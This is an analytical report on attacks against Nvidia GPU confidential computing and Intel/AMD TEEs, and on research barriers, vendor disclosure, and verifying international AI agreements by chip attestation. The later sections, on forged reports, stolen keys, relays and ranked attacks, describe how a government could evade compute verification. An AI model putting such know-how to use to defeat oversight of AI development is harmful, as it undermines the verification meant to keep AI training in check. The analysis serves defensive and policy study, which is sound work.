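*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for combined attestation results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The draft, by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, includes an optional field that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other (true, false or unknown). It assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, which rules out the usual way of running a model too large for one GPU.

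A stronger design would have the GPU sign a statement identifying the virtual machine it shares keys with. TEE.fail does not expose the GPU's signing key, so the machine's owner could not forge this statement or reuse a report from a GPU serving someone else. But the owner could still connect a genuine GPU to an unprotected virtual machine, forge the CPU's report, and read the data before it reached the GPU, so the CPU's protection has to be repaired as well.

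### Repairing or guarding the CPU

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing CPUs. New CPUs could use encryption that varies with every write, but Sakurai considers waiting for this unrealistic as of 2026, partly because such encryption would slow the CPU down. To stop DDRop, the CPU would also need a way to detect old data, because that attack does not depend on reading encrypted data.

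Other proposals are meant to show who controls the machine. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate containing the unique identifier of each CPU it manages. The customer compares this identifier with the one in the CPU's attestation report, and the comparison adds about 5 milliseconds to the check. It helps even if a key is stolen, because Intel's certificates tie each key to the CPU it came from. An attacker who extracted a key from a server at home could not use it to impersonate a server in Google's data centre.

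Intel has designed a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements. The essay on TEE networks reported earlier in 2026 that the software was not yet available, but by September Sakurai was describing it as part of Intel's attestation package. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that particular machines are where their operators say they are. The essay notes that checking every CPU by hand does not scale.

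These systems would help the chatbot company if it trusts a large cloud provider and wants to be sure that its virtual machine runs there. They do not protect against the organisation that signs the certificates. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to that organisation's own machines, and a government suspected of breaking an AI agreement would have that access.

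## What closed documentation and restricted access prevent

The teams that attacked Intel's and AMD's TEEs could start from specifications that both companies publish. Researchers looking for flaws in Nvidia GPUs have much less to start from, because Nvidia leaves most of the hardware undocumented, keeps the firmware closed and forbids reverse engineering in its licences. Many universities also can't get the machines they would need.

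### Undocumented hardware

Gu and colleagues list the lack of public specifications as the first obstacle to studying GPU-CC. Nvidia's overviews show the security processors only in diagrams. Its patents contain more detail, but companies word patent claims to cover many possible designs, so a patent doesn't show which design Nvidia built.

Nvidia's open-source code mentions a few of the GPU's registers, but no public document explains the rest. When a read returned zero under GPU-CC, the researchers could not tell whether the firewall had blocked the read or no register existed at that address.

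The researchers also found two encryption keys reserved for erasing GPU memory, but the driver uses only one. They guess that Nvidia may later use the other to protect the erase commands, which currently cross the link unencrypted, one of the weaknesses they reported. If so, Nvidia is already preparing a fix, but outsiders can't confirm this.

Missing documentation can also mislead researchers about their own attacks. The GeForge team believed its attack was activating some memory rows much more often than others. But GeForge flipped only about as many bits per gigabyte as GPUHammer had, which according to *GPUThor* suggests that the memory controller was probably merging most of the requests. Nvidia does not document this merging. The GPUThor team worked it out and flipped far more bits on the same hardware, showing that the published attacks had greatly understated the danger for about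 a year.

### Closed and encrypted firmware

Most of the software behind GPU-CC is either inside the GPU or available only in compiled form, so researchers usually can't make up for missing documentation by reading the source code. With enough patience, they can disassemble compiled code. Encrypted firmware is harder, because they first have to find the key or capture the code after the chip has decrypted it.

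Closed software limits research most on the CUDA path, which carries a chatbot's weights and prompts. Gu and colleagues call their account of how CUDA protects commands "reasoned speculation".

Firmware signatures also prevent researchers from trying out defences. In the early 2010s, Fujii and colleagues could still run their own firmware on an Nvidia GPU. Graviton, a 2018 proposal for a GPU TEE, required changes to the GPU's command processor. The researchers could test the design only in emulation because they could not modify a real Nvidia GPU. Nvidia announced its own GPU TEE in 2022.

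### What Nvidia has opened

Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules and of nvTrust, a set of attestation tools. Gu and colleagues depended on both, and intercepted functions in nvTrust to obtain attestation reports and certificates. Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied the counters behind PAGE404 with a modified driver, which they also published. Nvidia's engineers also contribute to the Nova documents on how the GPU starts.

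All this code runs on the host, so it doesn't show what happens inside the GPU.

### Licence terms

Under clause 2.2 of the February 2025 version of Nvidia's driver licence, users "may not reverse engineer, decompile, or disassemble the SOFTWARE provided in binary form". Other clauses forbid translating firmware into another language and bypassing security mechanisms. Users may modify the parts that Nvidia supplies as source code, so the licence permits the logging that Gu and colleagues added.

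Anyone who breaks these terms loses the licence automatically and has to destroy all copies of the software. The same happens to anyone who takes part in legal proceedings against Nvidia over the driver, so a university that challenged the ban in court could lose the right to use the software.

The CUDA licence, Nvidia's *EULA* (2025), contains a similar ban but gives users 30 days to correct most breaches. Nvidia's attestation software comes under a general software licence, which Nvidia (2026) last changed in May. This licence normally limits liability for free software to $100, but the limit does not apply to anyone who breaks the ban on reverse engineering. It also forbids publishing benchmark results without permission, with some exceptions.

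Nvidia (2026) has separate terms for confidential computing, which allow free use only for developing a product. That doesn't obviously include a university's attempt to break the technology. But Nvidia (2025) has offered a free attestation service for research and development.

An older Nvidia licence banned disassembly except where the law requires that it be allowed. The current driver and CUDA clauses don't mention this exception, but a legal right that contracts cannot override would still apply.

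It is hard to know how much research these terms prevent, because a project that a university's lawyers stop never produces a paper. Much of the published work didn't require disassembly. Rowhammer and side-channel researchers mostly run their own programs and time them, and Gu and colleagues observed CUDA by replacing an open-source library that it calls. Firmware research is much harder to do without disassembly. Hobbyists may have done so much of it partly because they rarely need a legal department's approval.

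### The US exemption for security research

US copyright law separately forbids breaking technical protections on copyrighted works, which can include encrypted firmware. The government reviews exemptions every three years. The 2018 security research exemption allows people to break these protections solely for good-faith security research, either on a device they acquired lawfully or with permission from the computer's owner or operator. TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, reproduces the wording in *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*.

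The 2018 version of the exemption applied only if the research broke no other law. The computer scientists Felten and Halderman had asked the Copyright Office to remove this and other conditions because they believed ambiguities in the exemption were discouraging legitimate research. The office removed it in 2021. In *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021), GitHub welcomed the new rule and told developers they could be more confident about deciphering other people's code to see what it does.

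The current rule is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). The law firm Finnegan reports that the office recommended renewing every existing exemption for which someone had filed a petition. The security research exemption remains in force, and the next review is due in 2027.

The exemption doesn't override contracts, so a researcher who decrypts firmware on their own card may be safe under this part of copyright law but still in breach of Nvidia's licence. The exemption also doesn't cover distributing tools for breaking protections, which makes it riskier to publish everything another team would need to repeat the work. On a rented GPU, the researcher needs the cloud company's permission.

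Researchers also face legal risk under computer-crime law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. According to ITPro's *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review*, the department warned that the policy does not protect people acting in bad faith, such as those who use a flaw for extortion. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

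### Access to the machines

The hardware available to a team largely determines what it can test.

| Study | Main hardware | What was unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues | RTX A6000 workstation card | Open equipment for testing GDDR6 |
| *GPUThor* | A6000 in the laboratory; rented A4000, A4500 and A5000 | ECC on the rented cards |
| PAGE404, by Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Grace Hopper machines at CloudLab and Lambda Cloud | Separate drivers for each tenant |
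| *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues | H100 and other data-centre GPUs | MIG combined with confidential computing |
| *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu and colleagues | Server with eight H100s | GPU-CC across several GPUs; direct encrypted access to the virtual machine's memory |

Universities can borrow chips through CloudLab, a shared testbed for academic researchers, or rent them from Lambda, a commercial cloud company. This lets them use chips they could not afford to buy, but the researchers can't open the server or attach a probe, and they may not be able to change its settings. A provider might also object to experiments like GPUThor's, which can make a card flag itself as defective.

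Researchers do their most destructive tests on cards they can risk losing. This helps explain why they have so much evidence on the A6000 and so little on the HBM in GPUs that train the largest models.

Researchers can own the right hardware and still be unable to test it fully. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could test GPU-CC on only one at a time, because their system did not support using several together.

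### How long the first attack takes

The table compares the year Nvidia announced a chip or generation with the year of an early published attack on it. The delay between the two would be shorter if a less well-known attack came earlier.

| Type of attack | Target | Announced | Attack published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | Fermi | 2009 | 2017 | 8 years |
| Bypassed secure boot | Tegra X2 | 2016 | 2021 | 5 years |
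| Leak between MIG partitions | Ampere | 2020 | 2023 | 3 years |
| Leak between MIG partitions | Hopper | 2022 | 2026 | 4 years |
| Rowhammer | Ampere with GDDR6 | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |
| Rowhammer | Ada with GDDR6 | 2022 | Tested, no flips found | – |
| Rowhammer | Hopper with HBM3 | 2022 | No published test | – |
| Misused GPU attestation | GPU-CC, introduced with Hopper | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |

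Nvidia now announces a new data-centre generation about every two years, so customers have often moved on to newer chips by the time researchers publish the first attack. A company might buy the newest GPU because nobody has broken it, but that may only be because researchers have had less time to study it.

Secrecy is only one cause of the delay. Researchers also have to obtain the chips, pass peer review and sometimes wait for the vendor to prepare a fix. But the history of Rowhammer suggests that missing knowledge matters a great deal. The first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card came five years after the Ampere generation launched. After Lin and colleagues published a way to find rows in the same bank, four more attacks followed in little over a year. Some of that speed must also come from the attention their paper, GPUHammer, attracted.

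### "No attack found" and "not examined"

The table lists no successful Rowhammer attack on Ada cards or the H100's HBM3. Hu and colleagues, and later the stronger GPUThor attack, got clean results on Ada cards, which is evidence that these cards are harder to attack. There is no such evidence for the H100's HBM3, because no test of it has been published.

Even a real test may prove less than it seems to. Suppose that a fraction p of all RTX 6000 Ada cards is vulnerable and that the test never misses a vulnerable card. Hu and colleagues tested eight. If they had chosen the cards at random, the chance that all eight would pass is

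(1 − p)⁸

If 31% of the cards were vulnerable, eight picked at random would all pass about 5% of the time, so eight clean cards can't rule out a sizeable vulnerable minority. The evidence is even weaker if the test can miss vulnerable cards, as weak hammering often does.

Gu and colleagues grade the CUDA path as unknown rather than free of problems. Product descriptions and news reports rarely make this distinction, so readers can easily mistake a lack of research for a sign of safety.

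### The argument over secrecy

Nvidia has understandable commercial reasons to keep its designs secret. A full description of the hardware would help competitors, and Nvidia's general software licence forbids customers from using the software to develop competing products. Nvidia may also not be free to publish everything. The CUDA licence mentions material from other companies and lets those companies enforce its terms to protect their rights. The Rowhammer defences in GDDR6 belong to the memory manufacturers, so Nvidia may not have the details.

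Secrecy also slows attackers down. The GPUThor team had to do a lot of reverse engineering before it could defeat ECC, and a criminal would have had to do the same. A delay is especially valuable when the flaw is in read-only boot code, which Nvidia cannot repair in chips it has already sold.

The classic argument against secrecy is Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on military ciphers, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. GPU-CC should meet this standard, since its protection is supposed to come from keys inside the chip. If an attacker could break it using a published list of registers, it is already unsafe against anyone who can work out that list.

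Publishing chip documentation carries some risk, because complex chips have flaws and attackers might find some of them in the documents before anyone else does. But vendors also learn of flaws through outside review, and secrecy hinders honest reviewers more than the strongest attackers. A government's intelligence agency can ignore licences, steal documents and buy GPUs to destroy in testing, none of which a university can usually do. Secrecy is therefore a reasonable way to delay criminals, but it gives little assurance that a chip can withstand an attack by a state.

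Vendors can also allow outside review without publishing everything. Google's security teams examined AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel's TDX in 2023, with the vendors' cooperation, and published their findings. Gu and colleagues cite both reviews among the work that uncovered flaws in these systems, but no comparable review of Nvidia's GPU firmware. They make a smaller request, that Nvidia explain the registers still visible under GPU-CC, which it could do without revealing how it builds the chip.

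## Disclosure between universities and vendors

Researchers who find a flaw in a GPU usually tell the vendor before they publish. In coordinated disclosure, they report the flaw privately and hold back the details for an agreed period, called the embargo, while the vendor prepares a fix or at least some advice. The vendor may then publish a security notice describing the problem and how customers can protect themselves. It may also give the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that companies use to check which of their systems need updating. Some vendors also run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

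Disclosure works best for software flaws, because the vendor can send every customer a corrected version. Many of the flaws that universities have found in GPUs are in the hardware, which nobody can change after the sale, so vendors have responded to disclosures more often with advice for customers than with fixes.

### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

Vendors make the official decision on vulnerability reports about their own products; Nvidia, for example, assesses such reports and assigns the CVE numbers. Other organisations can judge a report differently, as they did with GPUBreach, the Rowhammer attack that takes over the host. Nvidia told Lin and colleagues only that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. Google, which rents out GPUs, paid them $600. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy gave them a Distinguished Paper Award, one of 13 among more than 240 accepted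 papers, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

The German news site heise took the small payment as a sign that Google does not consider GPUBreach very dangerous, since Google sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google makes Chrome but not the GPU or its driver.

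Nvidia's decisions can be hard to predict. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23290* (2025) describes a flaw in Nvidia's virtual GPU software that let one customer's virtual machine read overall GPU metrics, which other customers' work may influence. Nvidia gave this flaw a CVE number but dismissed PAGE404, partly because PAGE404's leakage was coarse. Overall metrics sound at least as coarse. Nvidia may have treated the two differently because it could fix the first in software, while separating the PAGE404 counters requires new hardware.

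A company that tracks only CVE numbers can miss flaws disclosed without one. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reports that GPUThor, the attack that defeats error correction, had no CVE when it became public. Intel did not assign one to TEE.fail either, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

### Six disclosures

| Case | Vendor told | Made public | Vendor's response | Fix |
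|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 15 January 2025 | July 2025; code held until 12 August | Nvidia confirmed the problem and recommended ECC | None for the memory, but ECC stopped this attack |
| GPU-CC study | Date unknown | July 2025 | No public response known | None known |
| TEE.fail | April to August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Intel and AMD called such attacks out of scope; Nvidia acknowledged the findings | None planned for existing CPUs |
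| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | April 2026 | Nvidia said it might update its notice; Google paid $600 | None known |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | Notice on 21 August 2026, paper on 25 August; code planned for 15 November | Nvidia recommended ECC together with the IOMMU, and monitoring for errors | None possible without new hardware |
| PAGE404 | Date unknown | October 2026 | Nvidia acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue | None known |

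Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2025) on GPUHammer calls Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue", which is fair because CPU memory has the same problem. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025), Nvidia also warned that the risk depends on the memory chips, the platform and the system's settings. Nvidia's competitor AMD responded to GPUHammer on 3 December 2025 with a bulletin that listed its own cards with GDDR6 memory, pointed customers to ECC and thanked the three Toronto researchers by name.

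GPUBreach is the most puzzling case, because part of it is a software problem. The attack gets past the IOMMU because Nvidia's driver lacks certain checks, which an update could add. Nvidia does fix driver bugs that outsiders report, including two from the security company Quarkslab that it corrected in its October 2025 driver update. Yet in June 2026 the university's account of GPUBreach still mentioned only a possible change to Nvidia's guidance. Nvidia may have reasoned that an attacker can exploit the missing checks only after taking control of the GPU's memory some other way, but Rowhammer provides a way to do that.

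Accounts differ on how vendors responded to TEE.fail. CyberInsider reported that Intel, AMD and Nvidia were all considering mitigations, but AMD said it had no plans to provide any, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel thanked the researchers for their report, but its announcement left its existing position unchanged. The researchers recommended that developers protect their own programs, which would probably be expensive.

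In the GPU-CC study, Gu and colleagues reported all their findings, including the three confirmed leaks, to Nvidia's product security team.

### Nvidia's rules for researchers

In July 2025, Nvidia announced new reporting programmes with Intigriti, a company that connects vendors with outside security researchers. The plan included private bounties for some products and AI components, and a programme without rewards for all Nvidia products, according to *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025). David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, said that protecting AI infrastructure takes collaboration as well as technology.

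Nvidia now also has a public bounty, which pays between $150 and $15,000. It covers only the Container Toolkit, used to run containers on GPUs, and the CUDA Toolkit, used to write GPU programs. A university team that broke a GPU's secure boot would therefore have to report the flaw through the programme without rewards, unless one of the private bounties covered its work.

For universities, permission to publish matters more than payment. The rules of Nvidia's no-reward programme forbid researchers from disclosing their findings without the company's written permission and require them to follow any embargo. The rules set no date after which researchers may publish without permission so, read literally, they would let Nvidia delay a paper indefinitely.

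None of the six cases shows Nvidia doing this. Nazaraliyev and colleagues published PAGE404 along with their objections to Nvidia's response. Nvidia has also accepted reports by email, so researchers may be able to avoid the programme's terms. It isn't clear which route the universities took.

The programme also excludes attacks that require physical access to the victim's machine, which conflicts with Nvidia's promise that GPU-CC will withstand interposers. Breaking that promise with an interposer would be an important result, but nominally out of scope. Denial-of-service attacks are out of scope too, which would seem to rule out GPUThor's ability to crash a GPU, although Nvidia did publish guidance on GPUThor. The public bounty words both exclusions identically, so they may be standard text and not a considered decision about GPUs.

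### The cost of waiting

The researchers held back GPUHammer's code for 209 days after reporting the attack to Nvidia. They held back the GPUThor paper for 118 days and planned to keep its code private for 200 days. Nvidia requested the embargoes on GPUHammer's code and the *GPUThor* findings.

These figures overstate how much the embargoes slowed research, because conferences have long schedules of their own. GPUThor's code was scheduled for release on the first day of the conference where the team would present the work. The GPUHammer embargo ended in the same month as its conference. Heise reported that the GPUBreach team was waiting for its conference before releasing its paper and code.

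Customers had more to lose from the wait. Nvidia knew from 29 April 2026 of an attack that could defeat ECC, its main recommended defence against Rowhammer, and published new guidance 114 days later. If the chatbot company had followed the 2025 advice and turned on ECC, it would have believed during those months that its rented GPU was safe.

The researchers also told Google, Microsoft and AWS, but the paper mentions no warning to smaller companies that rent out the affected cards. OSG, the research-computing organisation, issued its warning on 25 August, the day the paper came out. It told administrators to check which GPUs they had, starting with shared machines, and said that updating the driver would not fully solve the problem.

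Publishing earlier would also have been risky, since attackers would have learned that ECC could fail before Nvidia had any advice to offer. An embargo is easiest to justify while the vendor is working on a repair. Nvidia could not repair the cards it had already sold, so this embargo mainly gave it time to write guidance and gave the three cloud companies time to prepare. Nearly four months seems long for that, although Nvidia also had to find out which other products were affected.

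An embargo also can't stop others from making the same discovery. Three university teams had independently thought of attacking GPU page tables, and a capable attacker could have had the same idea.

### When a fix may not be worthwhile

Vendors also have limited time. GCVE counts 326 CVE records from Nvidia in one 180-day period, almost two a day. Nvidia has to reproduce each reported flaw, decide how serious it is and test any fix on many products. A driver bug that lets any program take over a computer should usually take priority over a side channel that reveals which language model is running.

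Nvidia has nevertheless acted on some leaks that universities found, such as those through performance counters and the shared TLB. It addressed the TLB leaks while designing the Hopper generation, when adding hardware costs much less than replacing GPUs already in use.

Nvidia could deal with the PAGE404 counters in the same way. In the meantime, it could tell customers that MIG does not separate the counters. This would take little effort, and customers deciding whether to share a GPU should know about the leak even if Nvidia is right that it isn't worth fixing. The researchers also argue that tenants could affect one another through the driver on systems with several Grace Hopper modules, though they did not test such a system.

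### Funding and dependence

Public money paid for the Toronto group's Rowhammer research. On their GPUHammer website, Lin and colleagues list two grants from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada, one awarded jointly with the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). The GPUThor paper lists the same two grants, and GPUBreach also had support from the Canada Research Chairs programme. None of these declarations mentions money from Nvidia.

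The CSE, Canada's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, could have reasons both to get GPU flaws fixed and to use them. The researchers state that their opinions are their own, and they reported all three attacks to Nvidia, so there is no sign that this funding kept a flaw secret.

Saileshwar, who leads the group, worked at Nvidia Research before joining the university. In 2024 he and Nvidia researchers published PrIDE, a proposed defence against Rowhammer, and the GPUHammer website lists it among the ways to repair GDDR6. The group still published three increasingly serious attacks on Nvidia's cards in little more than a year, and his experience at the company may have helped.

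Six of the GPU-CC study's eight authors work at IBM Research, and IBM rents out Nvidia GPUs through its cloud. IBM therefore has a commercial interest both in knowing whether GPU-CC works and in staying on good terms with Nvidia. The study still reports several weaknesses and criticises Nvidia's lack of documentation.

Nvidia's influence over other groups is harder to assess. A professor might avoid a project that could upset a company lending the department hardware, funding its students or hiring them as interns. A team that depends on Nvidia's engineers for unpublished information might also soften its conclusions. Both effects are plausible, but none of the six cases documents either one. The cases can't rule them out, because they include only teams that chose to study Nvidia's products and published their results.

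Nvidia's reporting programme excludes anyone who has worked for Nvidia or been under contract to it in the previous six months, as well as their family and household members. If the rule covers interns, a doctoral student who spent the summer at Nvidia could not take part until the following spring.

Credit can also matter to academic careers. Nvidia's acknowledgements page for outside researchers lists many academics, some with CVE numbers and some without. It credits Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, who wrote MIGraine, with a CVE from 2025, and thanks Zhenkai Zhang of Clemson without one. It does not list the Toronto group, though Nvidia may have thanked them elsewhere.

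Researchers seem most likely to depend on vendors for hardware. They can test CPU memory cheaply by swapping one module for another, but GPU memory is soldered to the card. Lin and colleagues say they tested so few GPUs for this reason, since each one can cost thousands of dollars. The $600 from Google would not have covered another A6000. Nvidia could allow much larger tests by lending cards to universities, but researchers would need an assurance that they could keep the cards after reporting unfavorable results.

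## What the attacks imply for verifying AI agreements with chips

Suppose two rival governments agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size without first testing it for dangerous abilities. Chips that sign reports about their own work could show each government that the other is complying, without revealing either side's models. But the government being checked owns the chips, and it can spend years trying to tamper with them without anyone watching.

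### The argument for trusting a chip's report

A government that relies on such a report needs all of the following to be true:

1. The key that signs the report exists only inside a genuine chip.
2. The firmware that the chip measured is the firmware that runs.
3. That firmware has no flaw the owner can exploit.
4. The report concerns this machine and the work it is doing.
5. Both governments can trust whoever signs and updates the firmware.

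An owner who wants to lie has to defeat only one of these five. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, all five would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The reports also cover only the chips that a government has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes finding hidden data centres partly through whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

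### The signing key

Nobody has published a way to extract the identity key from an Nvidia GPU. But Nvidia's confidential computing also depends on the CPU, and TEE.fail extracted an attestation key from an Intel CPU. The premise that these keys can't be extracted is therefore false for some of the CPUs involved and largely untested for the GPUs.

The value of a stolen key depends on the rule the owner wants to break. If the agreement limits computing power, inspectors could require the owner to account for the time of every declared GPU. Each GPU has its own key, so a stolen key hides only that GPU's work. To hide a training run on 10,000 GPUs, the owner would have to steal about 10,000 keys and keep the chips working afterwards. Opening the package to read the key usually wouldn't help, because a chip ruined in the process can't do any secret training.

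A rule about testing is easier to cheat on, because one key is enough to sign a false statement that a model scored low on a test of weapons knowledge. Inspectors could avoid depending on a single key by repeating the test on machines that both governments guard.

### The firmware that runs

An owner of Nvidia's Tegra X2 can run their own code before the chip has checked anything. The Berlin team did this with voltage glitching, and Katze did it through a flaw in the boot ROM. Such code could measure the approved firmware and then start different software, so a verifier can't rely on the chip's measurements to catch a cheating owner.

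Nobody trains large models on the X2, and no one has published a similar attack on Hopper's security processor. But Krohn unlocked an A100-based mining card, which is a reason not to assume that the vendor's locks will hold. No one has disproved that assumption for current data-centre GPUs, though few outsiders have tried.

A chip measures firmware when loading it, so its report may miss later changes. A government can run any program on its own GPUs, including a Rowhammer attack on their memory. GPUThor used Rowhammer to gain control of GPU page tables even with error correction on. But to falsify a report, the government would probably need to alter the control processors' firmware or data. None of the published Rowhammer attacks did this, and none worked on HBM.

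### Flaws in approved firmware

This is the least plausible premise. GPUBreach exposed dozens of missing checks in Nvidia's driver, and outsiders have examined the firmware much less, so the firmware probably has serious flaws.

A vendor can repair most firmware. Inspectors could reject reports from old versions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that chips stop working unless they install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. The governments could shorten the interval in an emergency.

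The danger is a flaw that the chip's owner knows about and the vendor doesn't. A large training run takes months, so a flaw that stays secret for a few months could be enough for a violation. Updates therefore help more with lasting obligations than with a single violation that a government has prepared in advance.

### This machine, doing this work

The published attacks most weaken the premise that a valid attestation report describes the machine being inspected. TEE.fail showed that a genuine GPU's report can be passed off as coming from an unrelated machine, and relay attacks break the link between a report and an encrypted connection. An inspector who receives a valid report can still conclude that a genuine GPU somewhere is running approved firmware. That would be useful for counting chips, but it doesn't show what the suspect machine is doing.

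Relays work much less well against a check on location. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond and have to make a round trip, so

maximum distance = 100 km × (total delay − signing time), with both times in milliseconds.

If the answer arrives after 12 milliseconds and signing took 2, the remaining 10 milliseconds mean the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Forwarding the message through another machine adds delay, which can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. The owner would do better to steal the key and answer from a computer in the right country. The owner could also exploit an overestimate of the signing time, since each millisecond of error lets the chip be 100 km farther away than the inspectors calculate. A radio link is faster than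 fibre, so cautious inspectors should allow 150 km per millisecond instead of 100.

Checking what a chip computed is much harder. Nvidia's attestation report covers the GPU's firmware, not the customer's program, so even a perfect report would not show that a training run had stayed below a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking the computation as an open research problem. A verifier would need to work out which code ran and where the model and data were, even if the owner had disguised them.

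A solution would probably combine reports from many chips. For instance, 10,000 chips might each sign that they contributed 3 × 10²¹ operations to a training run, for a total of 3 × 10²⁵. Trusted software could then report to inspectors only that the total was below a limit of 10²⁶. Combining reports also makes small frauds unhelpful, since the owner would have to hide more than two thirds of the work to pass off a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations as legal.

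### Whoever signs the firmware

Nvidia, an American company, signs the firmware for its GPUs. The Chinese government could reasonably worry that Washington might order Nvidia to sign a special version for chips in China, which would pass every check that depends on Nvidia's approval. The US government would have the same worry about reports from Huawei's chips, and an agreement between the two countries would have to cover both companies' chips.

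Security research can prove that a chip has a hidden function by finding one, but it can't prove that a chip has none, no matter how many searches fail. Closed documentation makes failed searches even less informative. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests scanning a chip's physical layout and comparing it with the design, but doing this reliably is another open problem.

### Which attacks matter most

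Attacks can undermine an agreement by letting the owner make a false report look genuine, or by letting inspectors steal secrets from the data centre they are inspecting. The table lists the attacks most useful to a dishonest owner first.

| Attack | Could the owner use it to lie? | Could inspectors use it to spy? |
|---|---|---|
| Interposers on CPU memory | Yes, as TEE.fail and DDRop showed | Only if they can open the servers |
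| Relayed reports | Yes, if the report is not tied to one machine | Unlikely |
| Broken secure boot | Yes, but so far only on chips such as the Tegra X2 | Only with physical access |
| Power and electromagnetic measurement | Only by extracting a signing key, which nobody has done on a GPU | Yes, if they install sensors |
| Rowhammer | Possibly, but nobody has altered GPU firmware this way | Yes, if they can run programs on a vulnerable GPU |
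| Leaks between co-tenants | No | Yes, if their software shares a GPU with the inspected work |

Co-tenant leaks rank lowest because an owner doesn't need a side channel to learn what its own chips are doing. But if inspectors installed monitoring software on the GPU, that software would be a co-tenant. The attacks across MIG partitions suggest that it could identify the model and estimate the length of its answers. A government might refuse the software for this reason, particularly if the model was used for military work.

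Inspectors' sensors raise a similar problem. *Energon* identified families of language models from GPUs' power consumption and temperature, which is close to what an inspector would want to do. The inspected government would want assurance that the sensors record nothing more. Limiting their speed could help. A meter that reports average power once a second would show whether the chips were busy but would be far too slow for the published attacks that recover weights.

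### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to surround AI chips with new hardware that both governments could trust. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the work. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with all its memory and a small "guarantee processor". This processor would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out, and to part of the chip's internal state. It would sign claims about the chip's work and could also block work that breaks the rules.

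If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor would have no control over this circuit, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

The design would deal with several of the attacks. The report would come from inside the enclosure, so it would no longer depend on Intel's or AMD's TEE, and no one could forge it with an interposer on the CPU's memory. Attaching a probe to the AI chip would require breaking the seal. But power has to enter from outside, so an owner could still measure how much the chip draws.

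The proposal is to address the problem of trust in Nvidia by publishing the whole design and letting all parties monitor the supply chain. A group of governments could share the power to change the rules, so that none could change them alone.

Researchers have broken every generation of TEEs so far, and they might break a flexHEG too. Part of that record reflects deliberate choices, such as Intel's decision to give up stronger memory encryption, so designers who put security first could do better. But they would still be promising to resist a state with physical possession of the device, which is more than Intel, AMD or Nvidia has been willing to promise. The flexHEG proposal's designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

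### Reusing Nvidia's own security processors

A cheaper option is to give the guarantee processor's job to the control processors already inside Nvidia's GPUs. New firmware could do this without the owner having to change any hardware.

But the United States and China would both still have to trust closed firmware that only Nvidia can sign, and the processors would have no enclosure to detect tampering. This might be good enough to catch smugglers, who usually can't attack a chip's firmware, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty between the two countries.

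### Several layers of evidence

Governments don't have to rely on chips alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, any one of which could, if fully developed, check compliance by itself:

- security features in the AI chips
- network taps, which intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
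- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering

If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, it would escape all three only 12.5% of the time. A layered scheme can still catch violations when one layer fails completely, but a chip's report is unreliable if any one of the assumptions behind it is false.

The sensor layer shows how inspectors could check a declaration without relying on the owner's chips. The owner declares what its chips did in a given month. The inspectors rerun short, randomly chosen segments of that work on a small cluster that both sides guard, and check that the results match. They also compare the data centre's power consumption with the declared work. If 10,000 chips were busy and the declared work needed only 6,000, the owner would have to account for the other 4,000.

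GPUs don't always produce exactly the same result from the same calculation, partly because they may add numbers in a different order. Inspectors who re-run a calculation therefore have to tolerate small differences, and an owner could try to hide cheating within that tolerance. An owner might also design code and data so that a partial re-run would miss the cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting such tricks among the problems still to solve.

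A network tap on Blackwell's NVLink would record only ciphertext when the link is encrypted, so inspectors would need the keys or an agreement to leave the encryption off.

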